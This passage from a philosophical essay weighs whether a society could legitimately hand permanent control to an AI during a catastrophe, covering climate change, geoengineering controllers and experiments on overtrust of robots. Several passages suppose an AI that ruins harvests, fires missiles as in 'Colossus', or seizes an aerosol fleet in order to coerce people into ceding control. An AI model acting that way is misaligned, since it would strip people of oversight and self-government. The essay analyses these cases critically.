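Colburn also suggests a way of treating slow dangers that changes the verdict for climate change. He argues that a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, because one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. A long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the part the person has to carry out now is non-voluntary. One more year of human government probably wouldn't be fatal either, so people who handed over control to prevent a disaster decades away would, unlike the starving country, be acting voluntarily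 and be responsible for the result.

### Who created the danger

Hobbes and Olsaretti both reach their conclusions without asking where the danger came from. The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion made that question hard to avoid. In the simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a coercer who wants to stop someone from doing something credibly threatens to make doing it worse for her, and she refrains partly for that reason. A storm can't coerce anyone in this sense because it can't make a threat.

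Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing what happens to a person who refuses with the normal or expected course of events. If refusing would leave her worse off than that baseline, the proposal is a threat; otherwise, it is an offer. "Your money or your life" is a threat when it comes from a robber, but it could be an offer when it comes from a company selling a life-saving drug.

But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual beating, and a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick uses the baseline the recipient would prefer, and since the slave would prefer not to be beaten, he counts the proposal as a threat.

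These tests give different results in three versions of the famine:

| What happened | Hobbes: must people keep the agreement? | Olsaretti: is it voluntary? | Nozick: is it coerced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volcanic eruption ruined the harvests, and the AI can ration food fast enough only if nobody can overrule it | Yes | No | No |
| The same eruption happened, and the AI would work just as well with an override, but its owner demands permanent control as the price | Yes | No | Only if the owner already had a duty to help |
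| The AI ruined the harvests, on its owner's orders or on its own, and will stop only if people give it control | Yes, until a court releases them | No | Yes |

Philosophers disagree most about the second version. Olsaretti compares two guides who find a lost traveller in the desert. One lets her follow him out, and the other does so only if she signs a contract to work for him at subsistence wages for ten years. Olsaretti thinks the second guide commits an injustice because he sets the terms to force her choice. Bornschein replies that the traveller has no alternative because she is lost, and that the guide didn't cause this. This is true, but the guide did decide to demand ten years of work rather than nothing, just as the AI's owner decided to refuse an override.

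Kiener's *Coercion* describes two other positions on such offers. Feinberg thinks an offer can coerce even if the person making it did nothing to cause the need. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Zimmerman thinks an offer coerces only if the person making it is also keeping the recipient from something better. On his view, it would matter whether the AI's owner had, for example, bought up rival systems and shut them down.

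The third version happens in the film when Colossus launches missiles until the governments give in. Hobbes's verdict seems weakest here. He says that someone who promises money to a thief must pay until the civil law releases him, but if the thief is an AI that controls the courts, no independent judge is left to release him.

An AI acting on its own may also be unable to coerce anyone, since Kiener reports that almost all theorists require a person or group behind the coercion. Taken literally, this requirement would put surrender to Colossus in the same category as surrender to a storm. That seems wrong, because Colossus makes a demand and punishes refusal.

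Climate change doesn't exactly fit any of the three versions, because many people caused it and some contributed far more than others. Suppose a large polluter told an island state that it would stop flooding the island if the islanders accepted rule by its AI. This is an offer when compared with the rising sea they have come to expect. But it is a threat by Nozick's test, because the polluter, like his slave owner, proposes to stop a harm it shouldn't be causing.

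### Giving liberty away for good

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, denies that people can sell themselves to a ruler. He says the peace a ruler offers in return is not enough, because dungeons are peaceful too, and the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived peacefully while they waited to be eaten. The jurist Grotius had argued that a defeated enemy could buy his life with his liberty. Rousseau replies that a victor has no right to kill someone who has laid down his arms, so the victor is selling a life that isn't his to sell. This argument works against an AI that ruined the harvest itself, but not against one that offers a real rescue from a volcanic eruption it didn't cause.

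Rousseau also argues more broadly that a ruler who may demand everything owes his subjects nothing, so the agreement binds only one side and is empty. But he takes the danger of extinction seriously. His own social contract begins when the human race "would perish unless it changed its manner of existence." People then give up all their rights to the community as a whole, and since each remains a member of it, nobody gains a master. He adds that such a community cannot submit to another sovereign without destroying itself.

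In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argues that the law should not recognise a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery. Others should normally respect a person's choice because it is evidence that he wants the result, or can at least bear it. A worker who is free to quit gives new evidence of this every day he stays. A slave can't leave, so his staying doesn't show that he still accepts the arrangement, and the sale ends the liberty that was the reason for respecting his choice. Mill concludes that nobody should be "free not to be free." The same reasoning applies to an irreversible handover of control to AI. Even if everyone wanted the handover when it happened, their obedience 30 years later would not show that they still did.

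The best reply is that people in the starving country would die if they refused, and so lose all their future choices. Mill's slave loses all of his by agreeing to be sold, but people under the AI might still choose their work, their friends and their religion. Someone who cares about liberty should therefore want them to accept.

This reply seems right if the only alternative is death, but like Mittiga's case for emergency powers, it justifies only as much loss of control as survival requires. Mill accepts that the "necessities of life" constantly oblige people to agree to limits on their freedom, though not to give it up altogether. A defender of permanent rule would have to show that the danger is permanent or that the AI cannot help on any other terms. People would also keep their remaining choices only as long as the AI allowed.

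### Consent for other people

The discussion so far assumes that the whole country agrees, which is unlikely. Rousseau asks how a hundred men who want a master can have the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He argues that majority voting is itself a rule that people must at some point have adopted unanimously. A majority's right to set taxes doesn't automatically give it the right to abolish voting. Mill says that a person should be free to do as he likes in his own affairs, but not "in acting for another."

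The ten can't simply have a veto, though, because then the hundred would starve for the sake of the ten. Whichever group wins, the other loses something it never agreed to give up. So the majority can fairly claim the right to do what is necessary to stay alive, and the minority can fairly demand that it do no more. People who disagreed could perhaps leave if the AI governed a single country, but not if it governed the whole planet.

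People not yet born can't vote or leave. Rousseau allows a father to agree to conditions for his young children's preservation and well-being, but not to give them away irrevocably, because their liberty belongs to them. He adds that arbitrary government would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, in which case it would no longer be arbitrary. A defender of the handover can answer that without it there would be no later generations to ask. This is a serious point if the danger really is extinction, but it doesn't justify binding those generations after the danger has passed. A majority vote might therefore be enough for an emergency delegation that later voters could end, but not for an irrevocable handover.

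### What each account would require

Aristotle's standard for voluntary action is the least demanding. People would have to hand over control themselves, knowing the relevant circumstances, such as whether the danger is real and what kind of system they are dealing with. That could still be hard to know if the AI is more capable than they are.

Hobbes would want people who hand over control to get their lives in return and to keep the right to defend themselves. He also says an agreement needs acceptance by both sides, so nobody can make one with an animal that doesn't understand speech. An AI may not be able to accept in his sense, but people could avoid the problem by making the agreement with each other, as his subjects do. The handover would be coerced in Nozick's sense if someone secured it by threatening to leave people worse off than the baseline.

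On Olsaretti's account, the handover would be voluntary only if people knew of another acceptable way to survive, or wanted the AI in charge for some reason other than survival. A government could check this by first building up a grain reserve and then asking people whether they still wanted the AI to rule. Rousseau and Mill would reject a permanent handover even if everyone agreed to it. They could accept an arrangement that people were able to end, but that would be delegation rather than a surrender of control.

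## Whether climate change would force such a choice

Climate change fits the four conditions rather poorly, although it is the usual example of a catastrophe that might make people hand over control to AI. It could kill a great many people, but it is much less likely to force a whole society to choose between obeying an AI and dying, and countries already know most of what they would have to do to limit it.

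### How bad it could get

The United Nations Environment Programme compares countries' emissions with their climate goals every year. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the latest results, which show that warming could reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

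It could also get hotter than that. A Polish account of the UNEP findings, Geekweek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), puts the risk of passing 3.4°C at 10%. Part of the uncertainty is about how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, estimated in its Sixth Assessment that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause about 3°C of warming, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Climate Endgame* that this estimate still leaves an 18% chance of more than 4.5°C.

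Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected such extremes. They cite text-mining studies which found that warming of 3°C or more got less space in IPCC reports than its likelihood warranted. They blame the Paris Agreement's targets, which drew research towards 1.5°C and 2°C, and a culture in which scientists would rather understate a danger than seem alarmist. Even so, the IPCC warns that half to three-quarters of the world's population could be exposed to life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century.

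People often call all of this "existential", but Kemp and colleagues separate several outcomes:

- **Extinction** means that nobody survives.
- **Global catastrophe** means losing 25% of the world's population, along with severe disruption of vital systems such as food. That would be about two billion deaths today.
- **Global decimation** means the same disruption with a loss of at least 10%, or about 800 million people.
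- **Societal collapse** means that states fail or break up, with a rapid and lasting loss of wealth and identity. Many people may die, but most could survive.

"Climate Endgame" acknowledges that its 10% and 25% thresholds are partly arbitrary, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. Its main reason for taking extinction seriously is that climate change could set off or worsen other disasters, such as famine, war and disease, or leave people too weak to recover from something like a nuclear war. This is a good reason to study extinction, but not evidence that it is probable.

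In the decision model, handing over control was the better choice when people had only a 20% chance of surviving on their own. A catastrophe that killed a quarter of humanity would leave the average person with a 75% chance. For handing over control to be worthwhile then, even an AI with a 90% chance of success would have to offer a life at least 83% as good as one in which people kept control (0.75 ÷ 0.9). Someone in the worst-hit region would face much worse odds and might accept AI control.

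People in a failed state might welcome anyone who could restore order, as Hobbes would expect, but they may have no parliament or president left with the authority to hand control to an AI.

People may still believe that the danger is fatal, which is all the first condition requires. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called climate change an "existential threat", and some people will take this literally.

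### A danger without a deadline

Nothing in particular will happen on the day the world crosses the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, although the limit once looked like a deadline. In September 2026, UNEP said that the world would pass it within a few years and that the challenge had "shifted from avoiding overshoot to navigating it," as quoted in Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026). Overshoot means exceeding the limit temporarily.

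Delay does harm, but slowly. Five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, or about 0.02°C per year. In the decision model, waiting to test the AI was better than an immediate, irreversible handover as long as the risk of doom during the wait was below 25%. It is hard to see how an extra 0.02°C could bring the risk close to that level.

Tipping points are the best reason to doubt this reassurance. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would not regain its present shape even if temperatures later fell. One year's emissions could cross such a threshold, but nobody would know which year it was, so it would be hard to time a vote on handing over control.

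Failed harvests would be more frightening, and could turn a slow crisis into an acute one within months. According to a study that Kemp and colleagues cite, the yearly chance that the four regions growing most of the world's maize lose more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. People would then need food and a fair way to share it. Giving an AI permanent control of energy policy wouldn't bring back that year's harvest. If an AI only rationed grain, it could stop after the next good harvest.

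The danger also varies greatly between countries. Warming of more than 2°C would make many low-lying islands uninhabitable, according to IPCC assessments summarised in Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports UNEP's warning that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun." The G20 countries produce three-quarters of global emissions. In 2025, emissions rose in the United States, China and Indonesia and fell in India, Russia and the European Union. The United States has left the Paris Agreement.

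An island state would not slow sea-level rise by handing its whole government to an AI. The states whose decisions could slow it want different things.

### Whether intelligence is what is missing

An AI ruler would make most sense if climate policy were failing because it is too complicated for people. AI could help with some of the difficulties. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) describes systems that can spot illegal deforestation from satellite images, forecast conflicts over water a year ahead, and search for policies that do well against several goals at once. Better monitoring could also reduce free-riding, since a country is more likely to keep its promises if others can see it cheating. Removing carbon dioxide from the air may require new inventions. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would mean removing and storing about 320 billion tonnes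 of it, and UNEP is unsure whether anyone can do this on such a scale.

But these are all jobs for an adviser, an inspector or an inventor, and none requires giving the AI final authority over decisions.

Planning also does not seem to be the main problem in cutting emissions. To follow the path with the least overshoot, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges, fully carried out, would achieve 11% to 15%. Countries know the size of the gap and have some of the tools to close it, as clean energy capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected since 2015. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) quotes UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, calling the shortfall "a leadership gap."

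According to a 2023 Project Syndicate commentary, much of the blame lies with the fossil-fuel industry's influence over politics, and a ruler who answered to nobody would have no clear reason to tackle climate change. Enforcement by AI would also depend on political will. A satellite system can detect illegal forest clearing, but a government still has to fine the logger. Machen and Pearce note that making such activity visible improves accountability only where governance is already strong.

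The political explanation seems the better one for emissions. It makes the third condition (no acceptable alternative) more plausible, because good advice alone isn't enough, but it also makes the fourth harder to meet, because the same unwilling governments would have to agree to the handover.

### The pull towards technocracy

Frustration with politics can still make technocracy, or rule by technical experts, attractive. Experts might act faster and on better evidence than voters do, but voters lose their say. Coeckelbergh and Sætra (2023) discuss AI and climate change as part of this "technocracy-democracy dilemma". AI makes the dilemma more serious because the expert may no longer be a person. They therefore ask how human expertise should relate to AI, and at what level, from local to global, people should govern both AI and the climate.

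They also use the idea of a critical juncture, a period in which society can still influence its direction. In an interview reported in *AI development must be guided by global unity and ethics*, Coeckelbergh said that AI can be useful against climate change but that people must keep making the decisions.

Machen and Pearce worry that AI could narrow a government's choices even if the government keeps the final say. Suppose that a coastal region can't afford to defend every town from the sea, and asks an AI for the best plan. The AI needs machine-readable data, so it gets house prices but probably not people's attachment to a place. Somebody has to decide how much each factor counts, which is a political choice that the public rarely sees. If the data come from older models that treated poor districts unfairly, the plan may repeat the unfairness. The council then votes on three options, after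 the software has already removed most of the alternatives.

Accountability also weakens. If the wrong town floods under the plan, the council can blame the software company, and the company can blame the data. Machen and Pearce compare this with a formal state of emergency, in which a known leader takes extra powers, in principle for a limited time. An AI that enters government through everyday tools has no such leader to blame and no end date. They fear that talk of a "climate emergency" could make such an arrangement look legitimate.

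Control can drift to AI in this way without anyone believing that they are about to die. Machen and Pearce anticipate these problems based on what happened in other fields, so their article doesn't establish how often climate policy already works this way. Human officials also leave options out, and a council could ask an AI for twenty plans instead of three. Machen and Pearce propose modest remedies: treat the AI as one source of knowledge among many, keep its results open to argument by experts and the public, and value what is hard to measure.

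### A thermostat for the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the nearest thing to a real case for putting a machine in charge of the climate. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space. Nobody has used it to cool the planet, but volcanic eruptions have had a similar effect. BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* (2026) describes how Mount Pinatubo released 22 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and lowered the average global temperature by more than half a degree Celsius for nearly two years.

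In computer simulations, a feedback controller decides how much to inject. It works roughly like a thermostat. A very simple version would follow this rule each year:

new injection = last injection + *k* × (measured temperature − target temperature)

*k* sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 1.5°C, the measured temperature is 1.6°C, and *k* is 10 million tonnes per degree. The controller then adds 1 million tonnes. If the next reading is 1.45°C, it subtracts half a million. The controller doesn't need an exact estimate in advance of how much cooling a tonne produces, because it keeps correcting its errors. This is useful because scientists still disagree by a factor of two about some of the basic aerosol physics, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026).

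The simulations in *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) use a more elaborate controller. It adjusts injections at 15° and 30° north and south to hold three measures steady: the average global temperature, the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. If the north became too warm relative to the south, the controller could shift more of the injections north.

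AI can't decide what temperature the planet should be. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) uses simulations with targets of 0.5°C, 1.0°C and 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and the researchers chose all three. Lower targets require much more sulphur dioxide. By BGR's figures, holding warming to about 1.4°C would take up to 11 million tons a year, while holding it to about 1.1°C would take up to 22 million, equivalent to one Pinatubo eruption every year.

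| Decision | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| How much to inject at each latitude | The controller |
| How to correct a hemisphere that is too warm | The controller |
| What temperature to aim for | Governments |
| When to start and how quickly to cool | Governments |
| What to do for regions that end up worse off | Governments |
| How fast to cut emissions in the meantime | Governments |
| When to stop, and how gradually | Governments |

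*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) makes a similar division between an inner loop, which carries out the injections, and an outer problem, finding the best target temperature for each latitude. But it treats the outer problem as something to optimise too. The best targets depend on how much a degree of temperature change in Lagos should count relative to one in Oslo, which can't be measured. Governments would be delegating if they only let an AI choose how much material to inject, but they would be starting to hand over control if they let it choose those weights and couldn't change them later.

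### If the injections stopped

Injecting particles into the stratosphere offsets warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. The particles stay there for only 12 to 18 months, and the carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer, so someone has to keep replacing the particles until the carbon dioxide has gone or people decide to live with the heat. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Il termination shock può aggravare i danni climatici* describes a programme of at least 100 aircraft flying without interruption for centuries.

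If the flights stopped suddenly, the hidden warming would come back within years, an effect called termination shock. The economist Francisco Estrada and his colleagues modelled a future in which countries do nothing about fossil fuels and the world warms by 4.5°C by 2100, causing $868 billion in damage that year. Infobae's *¿De solución a mayor problema?* (2026) reports that injections starting in 2020 would hold the warming to 2.8°C and halve the damage. But if they stopped abruptly in 2030, temperatures would rise by 0.6°C in eight years, and the damage would exceed $1 trillion by the end of the century. A sudden stop would be worse than never starting, because people and ecosystems would have so little time to adapt.

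That scenario assumes much higher emissions than current policies imply, and the shock would be smaller if the injections were offsetting less warming. Estrada's team found that with deep emissions cuts, the programme could still be worthwhile with a 10% chance of interruption each year. Without such cuts, it would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance were a small fraction of 1% or the shutdown took more than 15 years. That limit on interruptions is demanding, since a programme with a 0.3% yearly chance of interruption has an 86% chance of running for 50 years without one, compared with about 0.5% when the yearly chance is 10%.

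Estrada calls this a governance paradox, because countries that could cooperate well enough to run the programme safely could probably cut their emissions instead. The paradox also suggests the best argument for giving a machine control with no override. Elections, wars and budget crises could all stop the flights, so a government that feared its successors would end them might want a controller that nobody could switch off.

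Such a government could solve its problem without handing over control. The danger comes from stopping the injections quickly, so the government could require a 15-year phase-out and leave future voters free to begin one. A controller without an off switch would still need people to supply the sulphur and maintain the aircraft. Nobody could stop the injections if they turned out to damage the monsoon.

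Termination shock would make people dependent on the injections, but not on the AI that calculates them. They could replace the software or do the calculations themselves. Because the particles last for a year or more, the operators could probably ground the aircraft for a few weeks to check a suspicious instruction without causing much warming. The more serious risk is that someone else, or an AI, takes control of the fleet and threatens to stop the flights. People would then face the fast, frightening deadline that climate change otherwise lacks, but if they gave in, they would be surrendering to a threat, as in *Colossus*.

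None of this could happen quickly. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, a non-profit that works on stratospheric aerosol injection, sets out three phases of research before any monitored cooling begins. If they ran one after another, they would take 10 to 22 years. A frightened government could try to skip them, but it would then be relying on an untested system.

### Pandemics and wars

A fast, deadly pandemic would meet the conditions better. People would see others dying within weeks, so they would be easier to convince that the danger was fatal. Governments already have emergency powers for such cases, and one country can do a lot to protect itself without waiting for the rest. But a pandemic also falls short on the third condition, because people can isolate themselves and doctors can develop vaccines without giving an AI any authority.

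War comes closest to forcing such a choice. An incoming attack may leave only minutes to respond, which can be too little time for a person to approve each step, and a commander already has the authority to delegate the response. This is why militaries automate some of their defences. But shooting down a missile is a narrow task that doesn't require a country to hand over control of its courts or taxes.

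Handing decisions to a machine in an emergency can also be unpopular, even when its role is narrow. The British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of COVID-19 and used a predictive model to calculate students' A-level grades. Machen and Pearce recount that students protested in the streets against results many people considered unfair, and that the government backed down.

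## Experiments on following machines in emergencies

The decision model could not predict whether people in danger would be too proud to follow a machine or too frightened to question it. Researchers have studied how people behave by simulating fires, shootings and drone strikes and giving participants an unreliable robot as a guide or adviser. In most cases, participants did what the robot told them.

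### The robot in the smoke

Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire for their paper *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it.

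The robot led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot again, now lit with red LEDs and using white arms as pointers. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

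Robinette expected people who had watched the robot get lost to ignore it in the fire, but he reported that all of them followed it, however well it had performed before. "We didn't expect 100 percent of people would," he told The Christian Science Monitor in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Following the robot also went against a common habit, because people escaping a building sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know.

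Volunteers questioned the robot only in versions of the experiment where it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Robinette's team divided the 42 volunteers among several versions of the study, so only a handful saw the robot "break down". The team called its evidence preliminary. The volunteers may also have had decent reasons to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so an exit at the back could have looked sensible whoever suggested it.

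In a blog post about the study, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, Schneier (2016) wondered whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. One of his readers suggested that the robot was standing in for the experimenter who had told everyone to follow it. Another pointed to the label on its side, since an emergency guide robot isn't meant for showing people to a meeting room. Someone who had seen it do that badly could still reasonably expect it to work in an emergency.

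### Past the exit and towards the fire

Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis, professors at the University of California, Merced, led a larger virtual-reality study in which the robot sent people somewhere plainly dangerous. According to *За роботом хоть в огонь*, a Russian press report in Подмосковье сегодня, 298 students took part, and each faced either a fire or a shooting.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the shooting scenario. A real robot meets the participant in the laboratory and explains that the researchers want feedback on possible new campus buildings. The participant puts on a headset and sees a copy of the laboratory, with the robot standing in the same place. She walks by sliding her feet in special shoes. In the first virtual building, the robot reminds her that she can go anywhere she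 likes and gives her two minutes to explore while it follows her. It later tells her that she may leave by any exit she can see. The researchers included these steps so that participants would not follow the robot merely because they thought the simulation required it.

In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. The participant then hears shots and screams and sees someone killed, and a nearby window shatters over her. The robot tells her to follow it. It recommends hiding when she could escape, and finally tries to lead her to a distant exit near the gunman, although she has seen others leave through closer ones. In a comparison group, the robot announces an emergency, says it will power down, and then does nothing.

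The 2026 study added a simulated fire. According to the South Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), the researchers produced the smell of smoke with a device worn around the neck and the warmth with a heater. They copied the laboratory down to the red stapler on the desk.

Of the participants who got dangerous directions, 59% followed the robot past a safe exit or hiding place and towards the fire or the shots, even though it had already lost its way twice. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also reports that the robot had admitted its mistakes. The share who followed was 69% for a humanlike robot that gestured a lot, and 46% to 49% for a less humanlike one.

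The 59% covers only the students who received dangerous directions, because some of the 298 saw the robot switch itself off instead. The Russian and Korean reports don't give the size of each group. If about 200 people received dangerous directions, which is only a guess, chance could have moved the result by around 7 percentage points either way, and roughly half or more would still have walked towards danger.

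Robots can also keep people in danger by telling them to stay where they are. Holbrook said in the UC Merced interview *How I AI* that more than half the participants in one of his studies delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to.

### Trust, or nothing else to go on

People might follow a robot because they trust it, or because they are lost and have no other guidance. If the problem is a lack of guidance, a government could protect them fairly cheaply with clear signs, drills or a rehearsed plan. If they trust the machine itself, they might follow it even when they have other guidance.

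Georgia Tech's experiment can't settle the question, because its published account describes no group that faced the smoke without a robot. It mainly compared volunteers who had seen the robot perform well with volunteers who had seen it perform badly. Both groups followed it, so their trust cannot have depended much on its record. Robinette's team suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. But the volunteers had little else to go on apart from the exit signs, which could also explain why they followed it.

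The virtual-reality study included a comparison that Georgia Tech's lacked. 홍 reports that 100% of the participants fled or hid when the robot powered down. They could evidently save themselves without a guide, so a lack of other guidance does not explain the 59% well. It explains even less well why the humanlike robot attracted about 20 percentage points more followers than the other kind, since both gave equally bad advice in the same building.

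Still, people can follow a robot without believing that it knows the way. Participants' willingness to follow was linked more closely to liking the robot than to rating it as intelligent, according to Подмосковье сегодня. The researchers think that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to stay close to others, and that this becomes dangerous if they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

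Repeating the experiment with a human guide who made the same two errors, or with a plain loudspeaker giving the same directions, would help to separate these motives. If people followed the loudspeaker as often as the robot, they would be obeying an instruction, and the robot itself would matter little. Schneier asked much the same question in 2016.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier pair of experiments in which participants played the operator of an armed drone and made decisions about other people's lives. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures of possible targets for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it showed enemies or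 civilians. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

A robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. After a participant answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants never found out whether any answer was right.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
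|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% of cases | 66.7% of cases |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People kept their answer about 98% of the time when the robot agreed with them, so they were not changing their minds at random. The percentages are shares of decisions, and one person could give way to the robot in some rounds but not others. UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), instead says that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds.

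This study contains evidence for both explanations. Participants had only a brief memory to go on, and the less sure they were of it, the more often they deferred to the robot. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer after a disagreement had initially been 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. But participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred more often, which suggests that they trusted its competence. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.9.

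Given those beliefs, changing the answer was reasonable. If two advisers disagree about a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, it is better to trust the one who is right more often. The participants' mistake was to think that the robot was more accurate than they were, when it was no more accurate than a coin toss.

The participants also had little chance of discovering that the robot's answers were random. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have recognised the robot as faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, in six of 12 rounds. But the participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and someone who is right 55% of the time should expect even a robot that is right 90% of the time to disagree with her in 46% of rounds, or five or six out of 12.

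The same problem would be worse for a government consulting an AI about a catastrophe. The less ministers trusted their own judgement, the less they could infer about the AI from its disagreement with them. They would need an independent way to check the AI, such as a record of its past forecasts.

### The same deference without danger

People also defer to machines when nobody is in danger. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own without much scrutiny. Using a calculator doesn't count, because a person can hand over the arithmetic and still be in charge of the problem. *The Machine Answers, The Human Is Blamed*, an essay on their work, reports that participants in their 2026 experiments answered 45.8% of questions correctly when working alone. The figure rose to 71.0% when they had an AI that gave accurate answers and fell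 to 31.5% when the AI gave wrong ones.

Trust explains this better than a lack of guidance does, because people using the faulty AI did 14 percentage points worse than people working alone. Some may have wanted to save effort, but the AI also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

When the robot disagreed with them, the drone operators in Holbrook's experiments lost 18 and 24 points of accuracy, more than Shaw and Nave's participants lost, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to danger. Shaw and Nave's results do show that people will defer without being frightened. Experiments on emergencies therefore have to show that fear increases deference, and measuring the increase would require running the same task with and without danger.

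People's reactions to a machine's mistakes are the best hint that fear makes them more likely to follow it. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made errors, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. In the smoke experiment, people followed the robot despite its errors. The robot's physical presence might account for some of that difference, though most people in the virtual fire and shooting also followed a robot that had got lost.

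Another experiment without an emergency found the same loss of trust. DT Next's *New brain study* describes how 50 people made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical ideas. These errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive. When it was expressive, people's brains also reacted as if a person had broken a social rule. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that this reaction made them take the robot's advice less often afterwards. All the participants were young men, so the result may not hold for everyone.

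An expressive manner therefore made errors more damaging for Pepper, but in the virtual emergency people followed the humanlike, expressive robot most. The humanoid had only a small advantage in the drone experiment, where people changed their answers in 68% of cases for it and 65% for a machine that only displayed text. Rambler's *Неожиданный эффект* describes doctoral research at Georgia Tech in which Sydney Scott-Sharoni found that people liked humanlike AI agents more but followed robotic-sounding ones more often.

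One possible reason is that people want different things from a machine in different situations. For a factual question or a moral judgement, they may want an objective adviser, and a robotic voice fits that role. In a fire, they may want company. If so, terrified people might accept a friendly machine that they would question in ordinary life, even though its friendliness would not be evidence that it could help.

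Shaw and Nave also found that some participants, whom they called Independents, rarely consulted the AI and performed much like people working alone, even under time pressure. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback on each question improved everyone's performance but did not eliminate surrender to the AI. This complicates the prediction, because higher stakes can make people check more carefully as well as panic. But nobody could give such prompt feedback on an AI's 50-year plan to stabilise the climate, and if the handover were irreversible, the results would come too late for people to take back control.

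### Whether anyone believed the danger

Participants know that they are in a study, so they may assume that the university will keep them safe and see no danger in following a robot towards smoke. Holbrook and colleagues define overtrust as underestimating the harm of following a robot, the chance that its advice is wrong, or both. A student who thinks "this is only an experiment" and follows the robot out of curiosity has not underestimated the harm, because the situation is not dangerous.

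The objection applies least to Georgia Tech's experiment, where people expecting a survey opened a door to find smoke and a ringing alarm. But the robot had greeted them as part of the study and was still there when the alarm went off, so some may have guessed that the fire was part of the study too. In virtual reality, nobody could think the building was really burning. When Holbrook and colleagues asked participants in the shooting scenario for consent, they warned them that the program might include life-threatening emergencies.

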